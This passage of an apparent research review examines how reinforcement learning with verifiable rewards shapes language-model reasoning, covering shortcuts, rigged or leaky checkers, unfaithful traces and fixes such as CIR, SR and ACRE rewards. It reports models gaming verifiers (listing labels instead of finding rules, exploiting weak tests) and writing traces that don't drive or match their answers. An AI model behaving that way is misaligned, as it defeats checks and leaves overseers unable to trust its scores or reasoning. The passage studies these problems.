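The theorem puts all unsound traces into one class with one average success rate. They are not all alike. Suppose the policy has three ways of answering a question:

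| Way of answering | Share of responses | Success rate | Expected advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound method | 0.2 | 0.80 | +0.75 |
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.95 | +1.05 |
| Guess | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.36 |

The average reward is 0.43, with a standard deviation of about 0.495. The theorem's premise holds because shortcuts and guesses taken together succeed 34% of the time, against 80% for the sound method. Its conclusion also holds, since the sound method has a positive advantage and grows, although the shortcut grows faster.

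The result depends on how training turns advantages into probabilities. If each method's share of responses grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage, the sound method rises from 20% to about 44%. By then the shortcut has also reached 44%, and guesses have fallen to 12%. The average reward is now 0.80, the same as the sound method's success rate, so the sound method's advantage is zero. Its share then declines slowly until the shortcut has replaced it. A team that stopped training before the decline would have seen sound reasoning become more common throughout.

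*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a real case of label-listing, in which models listed the eastbound trains in a puzzle instead of finding a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". The researchers trained two copies of one model with the same recipe and changed only the checker. One checker tested only the labels, while the other renamed the trains and cars before testing the output, so a true rule would still work but a list would fail. In the copy trained with the label checker, a gap between the scores from the two checks opened midway through training and kept widening, while in the other copy it stayed near zero.

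The same paper counted shortcuts in released models and found 40 on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. This fits the calculation, because listing the trains works equally well at every level, while finding the rule gets harder and so succeeds less often. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when given more computation, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. A better answer checker could catch these shortcuts because they appeared in the output, but no answer checker could catch a shortcut that appeared only in the trace and was followed by the right number.

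A model must also produce a shortcut before training can reinforce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) rigged a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working, while those trained with "python" wrote code they could not run and then boxed an arbitrary number.

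Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how common a behaviour is at the start and to its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses with the behaviour would have under a perfect checker. Common behaviours with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse, while rare ones with a negative value faded away. Rare behaviours with a positive value could still spread because they appeared alongside correct answers. This last group is the most worrying for reasoning, since a habit that usually accompanies good work can become established without visibly harming the model early on.

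### Guessable answers and long derivations

The push toward sound reasoning is proportional to a − b, so anything that makes guessing easier or derivation less reliable weakens it. How much it weakens depends partly on what counts as sound. Wen and colleagues require a trace to be accurate and complete. Under that definition, a is close to 1, because a flawless derivation ends in the right answer unless the model miscopies it. But a policy can only attempt a flawless derivation, and training makes the attempt more or less likely, so the relevant success rate is that of all attempts, including those with mistakes.

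The following cases are invented. In each, 20% of responses attempt a derivation and the rest are guesses. In the last two rows, each step of a derivation has a 98% chance of being right, and a derivation with a wrong step still has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer.

| Question | Success of attempted derivations | Success of guesses | Advantage of derivations | Advantage of guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
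| Open answer, short derivation | 0.90 | 0.02 | +1.77 | −0.44 |
| Four options, short derivation | 0.90 | 0.25 | +1.07 | −0.27 |
| True or false, short derivation | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.65 | −0.16 |
| True or false, 30 steps | 0.77 | 0.50 | +0.43 | −0.11 |
| True or false, 100 steps | 0.57 | 0.50 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

Small integers would belong near the top of the table if the policy guessed blindly, but it rarely does. If the answer must be even, positive and below 20, a policy that guesses only among the numbers that fit has a one in nine chance of being right.

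If derivations and guesses succeed equally often, both advantages are zero, so on average the reward favours neither. The mix then changes by chance and through any other differences between the two kinds of response. If guesses succeed more often, perhaps because the model has partly memorised the answer, the theorem's conclusion reverses and derivations decline. How easy a trace is for the model may also matter. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves, as its main theorem, that advantage-based training favours easy traces in a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. In that analysis, a question that only a hard trace can solve is likely to remain unsolved even after many attempts.

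In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. As a baseline, they used a reward like R1-Zero's. With this reward, accuracy on the hard test problems rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the share of responses with both a right answer and a trace that a judge accepted as sound rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%.

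Sound reasoning did increase, as the theorem predicts. But sound traces accounted for only 13 points of the 45-point gain in accuracy, and unsound traces accounted for the other 32. The share of correct answers with sound traces rose only from about 20% to 24%. Assuming sound traces almost never ended in a wrong answer, the success rate of unsound traces rose from about 41% to 89%. Guessing between two answers can't explain that rate, because it would succeed only about 50% of the time. The model had evidently learned to predict the answer well without writing out a sound proof. It may have reasoned correctly but left out steps, or learned regularities in how a program had generated the problems.

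The same recipe did better on puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must say which is which. There are four possible answers with two people and 256 with eight. Among traces that reached the right answer, the judge accepted about 65% with two people, 69% with four and 51% with eight. All three figures are far above the 24% for true-or-false problems, as one would expect if it matters how easy the answer is to guess. The share fell in the larger puzzles even though guessing kept getting harder, probably because the longer derivations outweighed the benefit of having more possible answers. Evidence from chess and arithmetic, where programs can check individual steps, shows that reasoning can even get worse under outcome-only training.

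### When the tests accept wrong programs

In programming, the check is often incomplete. A task may have only three tests, and a wrong program that passes them earns the full reward every time it appears. These errors in the reward don't average out as random ones do. By the logic of the three-way table, one might expect training to favour such programs.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment, fixing the design and the criterion for harm before collecting results. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a collection that has about three tests per exercise. Five training runs used the original tests as the reward and five used a set of about 105 tests per exercise, with everything else the same.

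Of the rewarded responses, 8.82% were false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The larger set has faults and rejects some good programs, so Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. By that estimate, about 4% of the rewards went to programs with real bugs.

The effect on ability was too small to detect. Models trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the others, but scored 0.20 points lower on new tasks graded with the larger set of tests. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a harmless effect.

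Zhang attributes the false positives to selection rather than learning, meaning that the tests let through mistakes the model was already making. Several observations support this. False positives were as common in the first steps as later, and they did not become more common when training continued to 800 steps. Fresh samples from untrained models contained the same wrong outputs. On the task where the most wrong programs kept passing the tests, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so the policy had not settled on one trick.

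Selection could still have done damage, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to code that the larger test set rejected. This did not compound, probably because a bug that passes three tests on one task is of no use on the next, whereas listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle and a policy can learn it as a general method. The models were also small and the training short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models, which may be better at finding what weak tests have in common.

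### Gains without information

Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, not far below the 29.1 points they got by rewarding correct answers. This is surprising because a reward that ignores the response should teach the model nothing. If each response gets 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin, sound and unsound traces earn the same reward on average, so a − b and both expected advantages are zero.

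Part of their explanation is clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by moving a token's probability. The limit is proportional, so with a typical setting of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move to between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits only decreases in that token's probability, so random pushes up and down no longer cancel out. This slightly but persistently favors whatever the model already tends to write. This model already tended to reason in Python code, and the share of responses that did so rose from about 65% to more than 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

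*Reasoning or Memorization?* accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that those tokens spell out memorised answers. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on freshly generated ten-step calculations, whose answers the model could not have memorised. Gupta and Joshi report that the same model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, compared with under 4% for a Llama model. Other researchers doubt that clipping matters much. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards gave no consistent improvement in experiments and sometimes made reasoning worse. The dispute is unresolved, but the gains from random rewards largely disappear in Llama and OLMo models and on the 2025 AIME.

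A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that rewarding correct answers taught the model to reason, especially when the model is a Qwen model and the test is older than the model. Wen and colleagues used Qwen models, so their results on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME could partly reflect memorization. But memorization is a poor explanation for their widest gap, which was on the 2025 AIME.

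## Do models trained this way use the reasoning they write?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by improving its reasoning trace, which leads to better answers. It can also improve the model's ability to answer directly from the question. The model then no longer needs the trace to reach its answer, and rewarding only accuracy and format does not keep the trace informative.

Yu and colleagues looked for both effects in small models that had not yet been through RLVR. These were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can score, including geometry, simple equations, ciphers, sudoku and matrix operations. They favoured tasks that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could sometimes solve before training. They trained on each task with GRPO, using 20,000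 examples, usually with eight responses per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They measured causal use with CIR, by cutting the trace short, and sufficiency with SR, by giving the trace to a second model.

### Results on 40 puzzles

In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17, so outcome-only training did not consistently raise or lower either measure. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was nearly settled before it had written much of its trace.

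Tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the link was stronger for SR (0.62). GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy already writes, so it has little to build on when the early traces for a task are vague.

CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, changes in accuracy correlated with changes in SR (0.57), but not significantly with changes in CIR (0.17). An accuracy gain of 20 or 30 points therefore does not establish that the model has come to rely on its reasoning.

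Two tasks show how the traces changed. In a geometry task, the model had to find a triangle's orthocentre, the point where its altitudes meet. After training, the model used its traces to work out slopes, then equations for the lines, then their intersection, and both measures rose. In a matrix task, the model had to apply a list of operations such as deleting a column, replacing every 8 with a 6 and mirroring the result. Accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a restatement of the operations in order, with no intermediate matrices. Results also varied within geometry. An appendix describes a geometry case in which both measures fell and the trace shrank from an explanation of altitudes to an instruction to use the formula.

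Results for the other models were similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. With 7 billion parameters, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks. Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a modified version of the training algorithm, on five tasks. On futoshiki, models trained with either algorithm wrote the same sentence, which says only that the player needs to solve the puzzle.

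### Training the same model to answer directly

A low CIR suggests the model did not need its trace. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model again on the same tasks without reasoning. They changed the prompt so that the answer tag came straight after the question, and kept the other settings the same.

On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished 5.3 points less accurate, on average, than the one trained to answer directly. Where either measure ended high, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. This is the paper's most convincing result, because the comparison uses only accuracy and so avoids the weaknesses of CIR.

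A model answering "without reasoning" can still work through a problem as it writes the answer. The answer to a matrix or sudoku task is a grid, which the model writes one token at a time, and each number can depend on those before it. Some of these tasks may therefore need no separate reasoning trace.

A trace can be accurate even when its CIR is low. A model might compute the correct steps internally and then write them out accurately, as a person might explain a sum they have already done in their head. The trace could still teach a reader how to solve the problem, but the reader cannot rely on it to check the model, because it may contain errors that don't affect the answer or leave out a shortcut the model used.

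### Expert traces before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both ended near zero, including futoshiki, counting bits and rotating a matrix. They prompted OpenAI's o3-mini for solutions that a student could follow. They then fine-tuned the small model on the text between the think tags, without the tagged final answer, before training it with ordinary RLVR.

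| Expert traces used | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples made a visible difference. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

That gain in accuracy complicates the explanation for the low scores. The direct-answer control suggests that these tasks simply don't require reasoning. But if written working can lift accuracy by 20 points or more, the tasks do reward it, and RLVR alone had failed to find it. The policy probably settled on direct guesses that were right about a third of the time, because its own early attempts at working were no better. (The expert traces also contain o3-mini's methods, so part of the gain may come from new knowledge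 of the tasks.)

The expert traces did not guarantee correct working. In the paper's example of the improvement, the model mirrors a matrix, crops it, and gets a first row of 5 and 8, but then writes that row as 5 and 5 in the result.

### Rewarding causal use and sufficiency

The other remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the accuracy reward:

> Reward = accuracy reward + weight × CIR (or SR)

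The researchers measured CIR at only ten points in each trace to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either CIR or SR generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also matched ordinary RLVR's final accuracy, although the ordinary model improved faster early on. The researchers did not repeat the SR runs because the second model required too much computation.

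SR still rose when Yu and colleagues rescored the traces with SR–, the stricter version that removes restatements of the question, so copying the question does not explain the gains. They had no comparable safeguard for CIR, which a policy could raise by answering badly when interrupted. A separate check using a language model was partly reassuring because it showed more concrete steps and explicit calculations under both rewards. The wording was less varied than after fine-tuning on expert traces.

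These rewards did not reliably improve accuracy where the model started close to zero. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the rewards containing no information about how to solve the task. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a question, all of them wrong, and two have an SR of 1. Under the accuracy reward alone, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. With SR added at a weight of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces wrong answers with easy-to-follow reasoning as strongly as it would normally reinforce right answers.

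Some of the printed traces seem to result from that kind of pressure. When asked how many ones are in the binary form of 102,202,527, a model trained with the CIR reward wrote a binary string containing eight ones and then stated that there were 16. The correct count is 17. On another task, it filled two lists with arbitrary-looking numbers and gave 557 as the answer. Neither CIR nor SR checks whether any step is correct, so Yu and colleagues are too generous when they say the two fixes "restore trustworthy reasoning" in their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

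A similar reward did less well in another setting. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. A correct decision earned 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.3 if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed the decision. Wrong decisions earned nothing, even when they depended on the reasoning. On a score that weights both decisions equally, the model reached 0.549 with the bonus and 0.520 without it, compared with 0.536 before training. These differences were no larger than those between runs with different random seeds.

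Mendi and Bent also point out that removing a trace can switch the model into a different way of operating, so a model may depend on having some text in the reasoning section without depending on its content. They compare truncated reasoning with neutral filler to separate these two kinds of dependence. CIR does not separate them, because a model that always writes a trace before answering may do badly when interrupted after ten tokens, whatever those tokens were.

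*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes changing the policy update, not the reward, so that information relevant to the answer has to pass through the reasoning trace. Training would then not need a second model to grade each trace.

### Does other research find the same effect?

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, conclude more favourably that RLVR strengthens the causal role of reasoning. They replaced a model's written steps with random ones and measured the drop in accuracy. Separately, they added a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In their ideal case, random reasoning significantly changes accuracy and the hint does not.

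After GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct met this standard on four of six tasks, up from one. The improvement came from resisting the misleading hint, whose average effect fell from 7.5% to 5.5% of the largest possible drop. The effect of random reasoning also fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, and on MATH-500 it fell from 90.2% to 72.9%. Resistance to misleading hints is useful, but the result agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that RLVR does not generally make models rely more on their traces.

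When Fu and colleagues started from the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, the average effect of random reasoning over the six tasks rose from about 41% to 65% after 2,000 training steps. Most of the increase came from addition and multiplication, and on addition the effect rose from 5% to 98%. Pretrained models often fail to write out orderly steps, so reinforcement learning may have taught this one to do so. Yu and colleagues started from models that could already write out their steps, which may be why they saw no such general rise.

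The same paper also tests DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long thinking section, then a shorter worked solution, then the answer. When Fu and colleagues replaced the thinking with random content but kept the original solution, it made no significant difference on any of six tasks. Replacing the solution cut accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 99% to 65%. This shows that R1 takes its answer from the solution. It doesn't show that R1 could have managed without the thinking, because the original thinking had helped it write that solution.

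*RFEval* (2026) is a benchmark that tests faithfulness by inserting flawed reasoning and checking whether the model's position and answer respond consistently. It reports that, within the same model family, supervised fine-tuning tends to preserve faithfulness, while adding RLVR-style training afterwards can reduce it. It finds no significant association between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks.

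The clearest evidence that this training can weaken a model's reliance on its written reasoning comes from an image-rating task. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models to describe a photograph's flaws and then rate its quality, with human ratings as the answer key. At test time, they showed the model a photograph but replaced its reasoning with a trace it had written about a different one. A model that relies on its trace should give a rating that suits the other photograph.

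| Model | Normal agreement with human ratings | After the swap, agreement with ratings of the photograph shown | After the swap, agreement with ratings of the other photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, before RLVR | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, rewarded for close ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct ranking | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B, before RLVR | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
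| 32B, rewarded for close ratings | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The figures are rank correlations on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images. Before training, the models followed the wrong trace almost completely. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models mostly followed the photograph, but the larger model was still influenced more by the trace.

RLVR had nevertheless improved the traces. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model used traces written by its trained versions, its agreement with human ratings rose from 0.60 to between 0.86 and 0.88. The trained models wrote more useful descriptions but depended on them less. Replacing a trace with meaningless filler made little difference to any model, trained or untrained. Wrong descriptions misled the untrained models, but these models didn't need a description to perform the task.

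Someone who wants accurate ratings should welcome a model that looks at the photograph and disregards a false description, but such a model is worse for someone who reads the trace to find out why the photograph got a low rating. Li and colleagues note that their test concerns how models use traces when answering, and that writing traces may still have helped the models learn during training.

### Harder questions and larger models

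Small models solving puzzles are very different from the systems most people use. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They interrupted the models at many points in their reasoning and forced them to answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity, and had a third model judge whether the unfinished trace had reached a conclusion.

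On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of general knowledge, the models often had their answer from the start. In 215 of 522 responses from R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout the trace. In one history question, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the outside reader all began close to chance, by contrast, and improved together as the trace went on, most clearly in R1. In GPT-OSS, the probe and the reader still diverged noticeably.

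Larger models therefore need their traces on fewer questions, but still appear to need them on questions that are hard for them. On the same MMLU questions, larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family held the answer earlier, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance. Boppana and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results show where reasoning matters in trained models but not how the reward affected it.

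Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the same dependence on difficulty by inserting errors. They took a solution that had led to the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B ended with a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When people checked a random sample, the last figure fell to 24%, but the order stayed the same. The contrast was sharper within arithmetic, where changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step calculations.

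A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was misled much less often, with error rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the same three sets. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning. That is doubtful, because the model was trained to imitate R1's traces, so R1's reinforcement learning affected it only indirectly. A low error rate also doesn't show that a model ignores its trace, since it may have read the planted mistake and corrected it. The two cases proved very hard to tell apart. The share of Gemma's recoveries that the judge classed as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave it.

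The low CIR scores on ReasoningGym therefore don't show that CIR would be low on hard mathematics. A small model can learn to fill in a four-by-four sudoku without written reasoning, but few models could answer an olympiad problem that way. Yu and colleagues' own results support this. Training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is just under the 50 points that seemed necessary on the puzzles, so that threshold is best treated as specific to those 40 tasks.

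The model relied more on its trace after training, but the trace could still be wrong. In the example printed from the end of this training run, the model had to find the area enclosed by y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. The model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculated the area as half of 6 times 1.5, and also got 4.5.

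## Why does written reasoning come to contradict the answer, and can agreement be rewarded?

The format reward requires a model to write a reasoning trace even when it can answer without one. Training may then improve the answer without improving the trace. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a model has to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. In its trace, the model concludes that the trailer is closer, but it then gives the correct answer, the traffic cone. The reverse also happens, when a model reaches the right conclusion in its trace and then gives a different answer.

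GRPO handles both mismatches badly because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the policy generates four responses to the question about the cone.

| Trace favours | Final answer | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cone | Cone | 1 | +1 |
| Trailer | Cone | 1 | +1 |
| Cone | Trailer | 0 | −1 |
| Trailer | Trailer | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the trace in the second row, even though its reasoning supports the trailer, and discourages the trace in the third, which describes the scene correctly. Huang and colleagues argue that reinforcing wrong reasoning that ends in a right answer makes the model rely more on whatever happened to produce the right letter, such as a preference for options in a certain position. They also argue that discouraging right reasoning that ends in a wrong answer pushes the model towards shorter, hedged traces.

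The two traces that favour the cone receive +1 and −1, as do the two that favour the trailer, so each pair averages zero. The answer "cone" receives +1 both times. The reward therefore trains the answer without favouring either kind of trace. In the notation of Wen and colleagues' theorem, a equals b. If the answer followed the trace in 95% of responses, traces favouring the cone would have an expected advantage of +0.9. At 60%, it would be +0.2. The less the answer depends on the trace, the less the reward improves the trace. If the answer becomes slightly detached from the trace, the gap can therefore grow.

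The trace may begin to detach from the answer because reasoning first lowers accuracy. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of questions about spatial relations in images. The model averaged 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when prompted to reason first. A policy that must write a trace but is rewarded only for the answer could recover the lost accuracy by giving the answer it would have given without the trace.

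Their outcome-only training run fits this account. The starting model, trained to imitate example traces, scored 57.7%, and its answers contradicted its traces 7.4% of the time. After 1,000 steps, it scored 65.1%, about the same as the original model without reasoning, and the contradiction rate had risen to 26.1%. Accuracy and contradictions rose together, but this does not prove that one caused the other, and Kancheti and colleagues later reached a higher accuracy with hardly any contradictions.

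Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, attribute part of the problem to GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The trace has far more tokens than the answer, so the penalty falls mostly on the trace and holds it near its old form while the answer changes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch first-person videos of everyday tasks and choose the next action. GPT-4.1 judged that the trace supported the answer in 57.9% of responses when the model was trained with the penalty and 70.0% when it was trained without it. Accuracy was also higher without the penalty on all three test sets. Removing the penalty therefore helped, but most of the inconsistency remained.

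### How far trace and answer drift apart

Most of this research concerns questions about images and video, but the problem also appears in plain text. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from professional exams in law and medicine. On the legal questions, contradictions became about four times as common, while accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5%. The table gives inconsistency rates under outcome-only training.

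| Study | Questions | Before or early in RLVR | After or late in RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | MathVista, mathematics with images | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | MMVU, video | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Kancheti and colleagues | Seven spatial benchmarks | 7.4% | 26.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | Five image benchmarks | 6% (step 60) | 19% (step 140) |
| Lin and colleagues | Law | 7.7% | 30.7% |
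| Lin and colleagues | Medicine | 11.3% | 18.7% |

The studies use different judges and definitions, so the figures are best compared along a row. Huang and colleagues report the smallest increases. Their human experts checked 50 responses from each benchmark and found that agreement fell from 88% to 82% on MathVista (a difference of three responses) and from 86% to 82% on MMVU (two responses).

Their option-shuffling test gave the opposite result. With outcome-only training, the share of MMVU questions where the model kept its answer after the shuffle rose from 31.4% to 49.8%, and it also rose on the other two video benchmarks. This need not conflict with the judge's result, because a model that ignores its trace can score higher on the shuffling test while its trace and answer agree less often.

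Cao and colleagues have by far the largest sample. They trained four Qwen models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and saved each model early, midway and late in training. They used GPT-5 to label about 719,000 of the models' responses. Inconsistency between reasoning and answer was present throughout training and often grew. It was lower on the spatial questions, where a model can often read the answer off the image, and higher on mathematics and puzzles.

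Multiple choice probably makes all this worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two tasks, solving problems from MATH-500 and choosing the better of two responses. On MATH-500, valid reasoning and correct answers almost always went together in every model tested, which the paper attributes to the large number of possible answers. Choosing between two responses produced far more mismatches, as expected when a guess is right half the time. The comparison is about whether the reasoning is valid, not whether it agrees with the answer, but a model can rarely contradict its reasoning and still be right when the answer is hard to guess.

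### Is the trace right, or the answer?

Huang and colleagues also analysed Video-R1-7B, a video model that another team had trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that when a trace and an answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the trace.

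The two results come from different models and different ways of counting. The responses that Cao and colleagues class as inconsistent include some whose traces reach no conclusion. Those traces can't be right even when the answer is, so including them biases the comparison towards the answer.

Huang and colleagues' figure is probably biased in the other direction. Video-R1-7B answered 62.9% of the MMVU questions correctly. If 2.5% of its responses were right by luck and another 18.4% reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer, its reasoning was correct 78.8% of the time. Chen, Ge and colleagues list GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark as 75.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning is unlikely to be correct more often than a much stronger model's answers, so some of the traces counted as correct were probably only plausible.

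Training history may explain some of the remaining difference. Video-R1-7B was first fine-tuned on example traces, and the resulting model, from which RL started, tends to end its traces with an option letter. Such a model can describe the right option and then give the wrong letter. Cao and colleagues instead applied RLVR directly to instruction-tuned models. The reward also makes their result predictable, because outcome-only training selects for right answers but does little to select for right conclusions in the trace.

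The law questions show a third pattern. After outcome-only training, Lin and colleagues counted 650 inconsistent responses, of which 285 had the right answer and 365 had the wrong one. A question can have several correct options, and only the exact set earns a reward. Most of the growth in inconsistency came from responses where the trace supported more options than the answer listed, or where the answer included an option the trace had not supported. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming less likely to rule options out. Inconsistency was more common when the answer was wrong (42%) than when it was right (23%), so it may partly reflect how difficult the questions were.

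### Asking again with the options shuffled

Huang and colleagues turned their shuffling test into a reward in a method they call ACRE. After each response, the model answers again from the same reasoning trace with the options shuffled. The model gets a reward for agreement between the two answers, on top of the usual accuracy and format rewards, and the amount depends on both answers.

| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Accuracy reward | Agreement reward | Total |
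| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACRE penalizes inconsistency very mildly, taking 0.1 points out of 2 from a right answer that becomes wrong after the shuffle. It does much more for a wrong answer that becomes right on the second attempt, raising the total from 0 to 0.9. In effect, each trace gets two chances to lead to the right answer, which helps correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer but does little about wrong reasoning that ends in a right one.

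When Huang and colleagues made the penalty harsher by lowering the value from 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.7, accuracy on MMVU fell from 65.6% to about 64%. Raising the value to 1 also reduced accuracy, to 64.5%.

Compared with outcome-only training, ACRE raised agreement, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. On the shuffling test, which ACRE trains for directly, the MMVU figure rose from 49.8% to 74.6%, but the figure on TempCompass, another video benchmark, reached only 17.3%. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video and 1.5 on mathematics. Most of the video gain came from a 4.8-point rise on MMVU, which likely overstates the improvement somewhat because the researchers had also used MMVU to compare reward settings.

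The method adds little compute because the second pass generates only an answer, not a new trace. In one comparison, training took 5.6 GPU-hours with the method and 4.5 without it.

### How likely does the trace make the answer?

Chen, Ge and colleagues' reward does not need answer options. It is based on the probability that a slow-moving copy of the policy assigns to the answer, given the trace. Every ten steps, the program updates the copy's weights to a mix of 99.5% their current values and 0.5% the policy's. After 1,000 steps, the original weights still make up about 61% of the mix. The copy can therefore absorb lasting improvements without following every fluctuation in the policy.

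For each question, the method proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the program keeps those that score at least as well as the group's average for accuracy. With a right-or-wrong reward, these are the correct ones.
2. The slow copy reads the video, the question and each trace, and assigns a probability to the answer that followed. The program caps this figure at 0.95.
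3. Responses at or above the average of these probabilities, less a margin of 0.01, earn a bonus of 0.5.
4. The program adds the bonus to the accuracy and format rewards and computes advantages in the usual way, without the penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

Suppose three of four responses are correct and the copy gives their answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40. After the cap, the average is 0.75, so the first two earn the bonus. Ignoring the format reward, the four rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The correct response whose trace doesn't support its answer therefore gets no reinforcement, whereas outcome-only training would have reinforced all three correct responses equally.

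The slow copy also receives the video, so it may give the right answer a high probability whatever the trace contains. Comparing responses within a group reduces this problem. The correct responses share one video and one answer, so differences in that probability should come mainly from the traces.

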